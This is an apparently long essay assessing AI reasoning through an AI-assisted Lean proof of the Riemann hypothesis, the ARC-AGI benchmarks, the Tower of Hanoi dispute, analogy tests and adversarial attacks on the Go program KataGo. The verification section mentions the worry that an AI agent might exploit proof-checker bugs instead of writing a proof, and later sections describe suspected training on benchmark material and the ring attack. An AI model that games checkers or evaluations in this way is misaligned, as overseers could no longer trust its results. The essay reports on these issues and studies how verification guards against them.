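Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", all of which a proof would confirm.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note linking to the proof, which he had written with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he said he started serious work on 6 October, made the breakthrough on 15 November and reached the generalised result the next day.

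The starting point was a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 of a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In that setting, the problem comes down to showing that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov's method goes roughly like this:

1. Construct an extra polynomial that equals zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to count several times. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, because the factor (x − 3) occurs twice. The number of times a zero counts is its multiplicity.
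3. Use the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. If each of N solutions counts m times, then mN can't exceed D, so N is at most D/m.

With a polynomial of degree 2,000, the equation could have up to 2,000 solutions if the multiplicity is 1, but at most 100 if it is 20. The method is therefore powerful only if the multiplicity is high compared with the degree.

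The usual way to detect multiplicity is to differentiate. The derivative of (x − 3)², which is 2(x − 3), is also zero at 3, whereas the derivative of x − 3 is 1. Whole numbers have no equivalent, because a number like 17 is a constant and cannot usefully be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude had to get around this obstacle.

Alpöge says he combined two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting and guided the work to the right situation in the full problem. There they tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one function with many symmetries into another, and each link does part of what multiplicity did for Stepanov. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, which for a weighted count of the primes up to X is √X links, or 1,000 if X is a million. He describes this as one of "tens" of such moments and says Claude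 "far outpaced" him near the end.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

The evidence for this division of labour is weaker than the evidence for the proof. It comes mainly from Alpöge, who admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Anthropic also floated on the stock market that week, so its employees had a financial interest in Claude's reputation. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false.

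Some press coverage said the proof was 250,000 pages long, a figure that came from a joke in Alpöge's note about a machine-generated version in English. He later apologised for the confusion, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic mathematician says 250,000-page Riemann proof 'was a joke'* reports, and conceded that the Lean code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

### What Lean checks and what people have to check

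The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, which dates from 2013, reduces the need to check a proof repeatedly by hand. An author writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps, known theorems or axioms. For example, the classic proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any number n, multiplies together all the numbers from 1 to n, and adds 1. Any prime factor of the result must be larger than n, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. An author who left out the remark about remainders might still convince a human reader, but Lean would reject the proof until the gap was filled.

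Lean cannot check whether the statement is the one mathematicians care about. An author could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean that 1 = 1 and prove it in one line, or add the real hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it from itself. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, gave this warning even though he said he was 98% or 99% sure Alpöge's proof was correct.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, before there was any proof it could have been tailored to. In ordinary language, it means that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where the actual function is undefined. Anyone who knows the subject can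 read this definition in a minute, so people didn't have to read 17 million lines to find out what Alpöge had proved.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had dealt with the main ways in which a Lean proof can mislead:

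| What could go wrong | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the real hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition |
| The code proves a different statement under the same name | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition |
| The author has added an axiom | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones |
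| The code doesn't compile for other people | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Malicious code interferes with the checking | The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code |
| The checker has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof |

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs in proof checkers earlier in the year, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof, although Breitner had never seen one do so unless asked to. He responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

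Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof checker con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its step limit, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Two older checkers returned no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's constructions. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them without it.

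The Lean and Mathlib certificate covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the classical one to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions multiply the terms of the zeta function by a repeating pattern of numbers. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps mathematicians compare how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with how many leave a remainder of 3.

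Sutherland's checks included this generalised statement as one of five main theorems, and both nanoda and con-leche accepted it. It therefore has strong independent support, though the communities have not jointly endorsed it. "Generalised" can also refer to wider families of functions, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that Alpöge's proof does not cover these. Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of them.

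A few hours before the certificate appeared, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". The same is true of proofs that people write and check by hand, since journals normally rely on a few referees, who can miss an error in a long argument. Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if the definition were wrong or if several independent programs had all missed the same fault, so it is probably more secure than most published theorems. The association's other complaint, that nobody understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, is stronger.

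### Masullo's draft, Conrad's criticism and the Clay prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo that was "all human, with no AI" (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years. In its 940 pages, he takes a completely different approach and aims at a wider family, the Hecke L-functions, which include the Dirichlet L-functions. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, had studied the manuscript for months and thought it credible, without major gaps.

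Masullo said the paper was not fit for submission. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* found that page 522 still has a note reminding him to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was sound. If the draft can be completed, it will show that a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, but its gaps are too large for it to count as a proof yet.

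Conrad told the New York Times that Alpöge's decision to publish without fully grasping his own proof was "frankly completely outrageous". Conrad was not neutral, since he had helped Masullo and had hoped to give him another year to polish the draft. But other mathematicians share his view that an author should be able to explain a proof. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, tells his students that understanding is the goal, yet he defended Alpöge. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf without claiming to have written it. A proof's correctness does not settle whether it involves any understanding if nobody has absorbed it.

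The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the announcement was "of historic significance" but that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. No solution could have met these conditions within weeks, so the delay is not a sign of doubt about the proof.

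### Speed, breadth, persistence and originality

Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doesn't consider the proof mathematics at all. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. The comparison works if the point of mathematics is the insight people gain on the way to a proof. It works less well as a point about reasoning, because a helicopter skips the climb, but a Lean proof must include every logical step.

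Still, a mathematician and a model produced this proof together. The proof is good evidence that the pair did something no mathematician had done alone, but finding out what the model did better than people takes more work.

Speed is the easiest to establish. The work took 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, and someone who wrote 1,000 lines of Lean a day would need almost 48 years to write as much code. The true advantage is smaller, since Alpöge said that the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary. The 41 days also exclude the years he spent learning tools that might help with the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student. Even with a generous allowance for both, no person works nearly this fast.

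The proof also draws on a wide range of modern number theory. Alpöge, a number theorist, wrote that he had little mastery of some of the theory Claude used, particularly automorphic forms (functions with many symmetries) on larger groups. Claude could therefore use a broader range of knowledge than a leading specialist. It didn't necessarily know more than number theorists do collectively, since others are experts in the areas Alpöge found unfamiliar. But those experts would have had to notice that their methods were relevant and work together, while Claude could combine the methods itself.

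An earlier attempt provides better evidence about persistence. In August Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It wrote 31 million tokens over the two sessions.

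Claude tried 650 ideas and then started again in earnest the same week, which few people would do. But it was Sumner who decided to continue, sending Claude back to work and repeatedly sending messages such as "keep going". That decision matters because a mathematician who works on one problem for 12 years has to make it many times.

The second session produced a new lower bound on the share of nontrivial zeros whose real part is 1/2, but no proof of the hypothesis. Maynard told Scientific American at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not have proved it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would still make up 0% of the total.

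The August attempt comes closest to testing what Claude could do without a mathematician. Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model, and it failed to prove the hypothesis. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge, using a different method that he had steered it towards. This suggests that his guidance mattered, but the November model may also have been better, and it had about six weeks instead of a few days. A fair test would give the November model the same time and computing power with only a non-mathematician's encouragement.

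Originality is the hardest to judge. Stepanov's method is more than 50 years old, theta lifts were already a standard tool, and Alpöge supplied the setting in which the two were combined. Originality is similarly in doubt for Navier–Stokes. A Mastodon user called theHigherGeometer (2026) credits OpenAI's success to a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun, and quotes a Clay rule that allows the institute to include people in an award for their earlier work.

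Human mathematicians build on earlier work too. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by a route that Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet had opened, and nobody calls his proof unoriginal. If a human collaborator had suggested the √X links and dozens of other ideas that astonished a leading number theorist, mathematicians would credit that person with original work. By this standard, Claude's contribution was original if Alpöge's account is accurate. This doesn't show that Claude is more original than the best mathematicians, because there is no record of it choosing a promising approach to the whole problem without help.

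In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said people valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains either. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of its methods, and Alpöge expects others to find much shorter arguments. A shorter proof would make it easier to assign credit between Alpöge and Claude. The case for Claude's originality will be much stronger if that proof still needs the ideas Claude suggested, but if a simple step from Alpöge's toy setting can replace them, the main insight was his.

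## Can they solve kinds of problem they have not met before?

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude's training data presumably covered the surrounding mathematics in depth. A puzzle with newly invented rules requires little knowledge, so a system that has read most of the internet gains less from its reading. Researchers therefore usually use unfamiliar problems to distinguish reasoning from recall.

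Novelty is a matter of degree, though. The multiplication problem 48,713 × 9,062 may never have appeared in print, but it is a familiar kind of problem with a familiar method. Even a secret puzzle may be new only in its details if developers have trained a model on thousands of similar ones.

### Coloured grids

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

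In one of the public tasks, the first grid is 3×3 and the second is 9×9. The rule is to divide the large grid into nine blocks and copy the small grid into each block whose position matches a coloured cell in the small grid. If the small grid has four coloured cells, the large one gets four copies, with 16 coloured cells in total. A solver who thought the rule was to enlarge the small grid would colour 36 cells and fail.

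For years programs did badly at solving new kinds of problem. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports scores below 20% until 2024. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, credits the later rise largely to reasoning models. Language models that answer without a chain of thought still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

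ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in one task. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. They averaged 60%, and at least two people solved each task within two attempts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0%, according to a spring 2025 forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, reached 24%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), well above the average person.

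Some of this progress probably came from practice. The foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve new grid tasks, check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. It suspects that something like this happened, whether by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its chain of thought. These match ARC's official colour code, but the test presents the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or which colour each number stands for. So ARC material was in the training data, although this doesn't show how much it raised the score.

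A model can also get the right grid by the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger and colleagues (2025) gave models and people a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state their rule as well as produce the grid. When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 was about as accurate as people, but its rules more often relied on accidental features, such as the numbers used to represent the colours. Counting only correct grids therefore somewhat overstates how often the model found the rule the puzzle's designer intended.

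### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No one explains the goal or the rules. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried not to make them resemble existing video games. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

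One of the 25 public games, tu93, is a kind of maze with nine levels. A player has to find out what the controls do and where to go, then deal with guards, and later predict the movements of patrols. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones. Of 13 people who tried it, nine finished, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation tested over 450 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished, and gave them one attempt at each game. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest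 game, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. For each level:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

- a is the number of actions the model took.
- h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Testers stop a model at five times the baseline, where it would get only 4%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions makes it hard to score well by trial and error. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking between them doesn't lower the score.

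Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and total 15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns it 0.25, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A player can't make up for an unfinished level by being quick on the others, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

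People average well below 100% by this measure. Of the ten people who played the game ft09, four finished all six levels and two didn't complete the first. If the weights work the same way for six levels, the ten players' average score was at most about 46%, however efficient they were. Alberto's July 2026 essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says humans "reliably score >90%", which is too generous. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game about as efficiently as the median player who completed that level.

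### From 0.5% to 99.9%

In a contest on a preview of the games in summer 2025, the winner was a small network that learnt which actions changed the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by searching widely. When the full benchmark came out, the best language models scored far less than that on a larger and different set of games. The scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Tested | Standard conditions | With the developer's own memory settings |
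|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By early July 2026 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first score depends slightly on the version of the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.37% as the best result at launch, when scores were measured against the second-best person rather than the median. That change can't explain the later rise, since ARC Prize says it added only about half a percentage point.

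Both of Astra's scores were records in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Models that work out the rules generally play about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected before the launch that even a model that finished a game would need much more exploration than a person.

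Astra's notes from the games give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run code, it tackled tu93 by writing one program to find routes through the maze, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, and then a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people in the study had no such tools, so this test is better evidence of what Astra can do with a computer than of how it compares with them.

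### What the two harnesses measure

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses treated its memory differently. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward but loses its hidden reasoning between turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the record when it gets too long.

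OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. In OpenAI's own run with both settings on, the score rose to 38.3%. Chollet responded in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that testers should not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost.

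Memory made more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its work in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

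Most of Astra's failures in the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had already worked out, not from an inability to work it out. A person in the same position would forget everything after each move except what they had written down. The human testers kept their memories, so the adapter is closer to their conditions. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it is the same for all of them. TNW admits that its first report wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

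A harness can also contain its designers' solutions. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on the game bp35. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't transfer to new games. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the zero on bp35. It is one of the hardest games for people, but at least ten of the 14 people who played it completed six or more of its nine levels.

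The foundation also concluded from the 97.1% that the models could already perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) takes the opposite position in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The Duke harness doesn't settle this, because it let the model run programs on earlier frames, and a program that finds the objects in a grid of numbers helps the model perceive the grid. If the November paper is right, the low scores in spring were partly due to poor perception and understated how well models could reason.

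### How new were the games?

Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games. The foundation made the secret games different from the public ones to limit the benefit of such training, but it can't remove that benefit entirely.

Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, suggest that Opus 5 did benefit. Opus 5 improved enormously over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but far less on Witness, where it scored 43.4, about level with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. One game is weak evidence, and the report of his results doesn't cover Astra.

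People bring experience to these games too. Someone who has played a few video games will quickly suspect that a shape blocking a corridor is an enemy. The comparison is unfair only if the model's practice was much closer to the test than people's was, which could easily be true because a company can generate millions of practice games. Still, the exact rules and levels were new to Astra, and it learned them in fewer actions than people did. This is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules in small, closed worlds that respond the same way every time. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

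The 99.9% run was also expensive, costing $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, well before these results, Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) persuaded many people that reasoning models could not really reason. It tested ordinary language models and reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder without changing the rules. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy versions, the reasoning models did better on medium versions, and neither solved any of the hard ones.

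The best-known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves:

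T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, although the method stays the same. Apple asked for a complete list of moves and marked an answer wrong if it contained any mistake. The table below shows what this requires, assuming that each move takes ten tokens to write and that a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

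| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Apple allowed the models about 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, no model could have finished the list of moves for 13 discs or more, even with the correct method. A person who wrote one move per second would need over nine hours for 15 discs and would very probably make a mistake. We therefore can't tell from a score of zero on the longest versions whether the model could find the solution by reasoning.

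Alex Lawsen made this objection within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. He noted that models sometimes wrote that they would stop because the list was getting too long. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. Apple had also tested models on river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple had counted the models' answers to the impossible ones as failures. He later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the impossible puzzles were a real error in Apple's paper.

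Length doesn't explain everything Apple found. The models were already failing at eight to ten discs, where the list of moves fits easily into 64,000 tokens. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, and giving them the method in the prompt hardly helped. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) had models solve the puzzle in smaller pieces, and they still struggled at around eight discs. The models did solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but these are easier than their size suggests, because a boat that holds four can take any number of pairs across by repeating one short routine.

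Reasoning includes carrying out a known method without mistakes, and the models of early 2025 were not good at this over hundreds of steps. But engineers can compensate for this weakness. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model and took several votes on it, so that an occasional mistake didn't ruin the solution. Their result shows that a long chain of steps is no barrier in itself, but because the researchers supplied the method and divided the task into steps, it isn't evidence that the model could plan.

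The puzzle is also a poor test of novelty, because it dates from 1883 and many textbooks include a program that solves it. A model that writes such a program avoids having to write out a long solution, but it may only be reproducing one from its training data.

### Altered alphabets

Changing the rules of a familiar puzzle makes it a better test, because an answer from memory will then be wrong. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this by scrambling the alphabet in the letter puzzles from *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023).

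Lewis and Mitchell tested people, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on letter puzzles with rearranged alphabets. In the ordinary alphabet, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". If e and m swap places, the alphabet runs a b c d m f g h i j k l e n and continues as usual, so "a b c d" becomes "a b c m" and "i j k l" should become "i j k e". A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer "i j k m". People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse the more letters Lewis and Mitchell moved.

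Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested their defence that the models failed the altered puzzles only because they were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find each letter's position, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. The code only looked up positions, so GPT-4 still had to work out which relation to apply. This supports their explanation, at least for letter strings.

Lewis and Mitchell then found weaknesses that counting doesn't explain. Some of the original puzzles were 3×3 tables of digits with the last cell blank. When they moved the blank to another cell, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did worse. On analogies between stories, the models' choices depended on the order of the answers. Stevenson and colleagues (2024) found that children and adults who could solve letter puzzles in the Latin alphabet could also solve them in Greek letters or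 with an invented list of symbols, while the models' performance fell.

These results all concern models from 2024 or earlier. A reasoning model can write out the position of every letter before it answers, which removes the obstacle that Webb and colleagues identified. Models also now solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require more abstraction than a swapped pair of letters. Lewis and Mitchell were right that the early models' ability was fragile, but their results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Their method is still useful, because a model that has learnt a general way of drawing analogies should do equally well wherever the blank is.

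### Beating a champion at Go

Programs have played Go better than any human since about 2017. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when no empty point is left next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

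It won with a trick rather than by playing Go well in the usual sense. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and slowly filled in the empty points beside it. KataGo treated the ring as safe and didn't defend it until it was too late. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, used it to beat a top-rated KataGo program in 14 games out of 15, without computer help during the games. The trick also worked against other leading programs.

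KataGo had learnt mainly by playing millions of games against itself, and rings of this sort presumably came up too rarely for the network to learn to evaluate them. A strong human player would spot the danger, because the rule about empty points applies to a ring just as it does to any other group. KataGo had seemed to apply that rule perfectly, but what it had learnt covered only the kinds of position that usually came up.

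Attempts to repair the flaw have had limited success. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had made the first by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers made the other two by training the program against new attackers over several rounds, and by replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each defended program won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

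KataGo is a narrow program and not a language model, so Astra may not share its weakness. But the case shows that a high average score does not establish a general ability. KataGo would have had a nearly perfect record against human champions, and testing it against more champions would not have revealed the flaw. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wanted games that were new and that people could solve, and did not search for games that one particular model would lose. A comparable test for Astra would be to train a second system to invent games that people find easy and Astra fails, then see whether Astra still fails at them after losing a few times.

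## Do they out-reason students and professionals?

Few jobs are like solving a puzzle with newly invented rules. Doctors, forecasters, campaigners and researchers apply a lot of background knowledge to incomplete information, and may not find out for months whether they were right. Researchers first compared language models with people on written tests for students, and have since compared them on emergency patients' cases, forecasting tournaments and unpublished research.

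### o1-preview against students

In December 2024 Latif and colleagues asked whether OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview could outperform people at higher-order thinking, mostly in the educational sense of analysing, evaluating and creating. They tested the model in seven domains and took the human scores from earlier studies. Some domains had two tests, and this table gives one for each:

| Domain | Test | o1-preview | People |
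|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | Ennis-Weir essay test, out of 29 | 24.33 | Postgraduates 18.39, undergraduates 13.8 |
| Systematic thinking | Explaining why Lake Urmia in Iran shrank | 46.1 | Undergraduates 20.08 |
| Computational thinking | Algorithmic Thinking Test for Adults, out of 20 | 20 | Experts 14.63, novices 9.11 |
| Data literacy | Using data, out of 9 | 8.60 | Trainee teachers 4.17 |
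| Creative thinking | Originality of uses for everyday objects, out of 5 | 2.98 | University students 1.74 |
| Logical reasoning | Questions from China's civil service exam | 90% | 86% |
| Scientific reasoning | Test of Scientific Literacy Skills | 99% | Biology experts 91%, best student group 85% |

People taking the Ennis-Weir test write an essay that assesses arguments and identifies faults such as circular reasoning or an unrepresentative sample. The model's 24.33 is the average of its scores on three prompts. It scored 20 with a plain prompt, 26 when told to answer as a college student and 27 as a graduate student. With the plain prompt, its lead over the postgraduates was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

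The human groups also differed in training. The undergraduates who averaged 13.8 were American first-years who had just taken a compulsory critical thinking course, while the postgraduates were online volunteers with no special training. Latif and colleagues write that the model beat "human experts" in five domains, but most of the people in their comparisons were students.

Some of the scoring favoured the model. The Lake Urmia test counts the variables, causal links and feedback loops in an answer, so a long answer can score well just by mentioning more of them. In computational thinking, the error counted against the model. Latif and colleagues report a weakness in problem-solving because the model scored 1 out of 5 on that part of a second test, where people averaged 3.68. But that test is a questionnaire on which people rate themselves, so the 1 only records how the model described itself.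 The model got full marks on the test that contained actual problems.

The algorithmic test is better evidence, because o1-preview answered all 20 questions correctly in each of five rounds, while even mathematicians averaged 15.7. By late 2024, a language model could outscore typical students on several written tests. o1-preview is now two years old, and these scores are weak evidence of how current models compare with professionals.

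### Diagnosis

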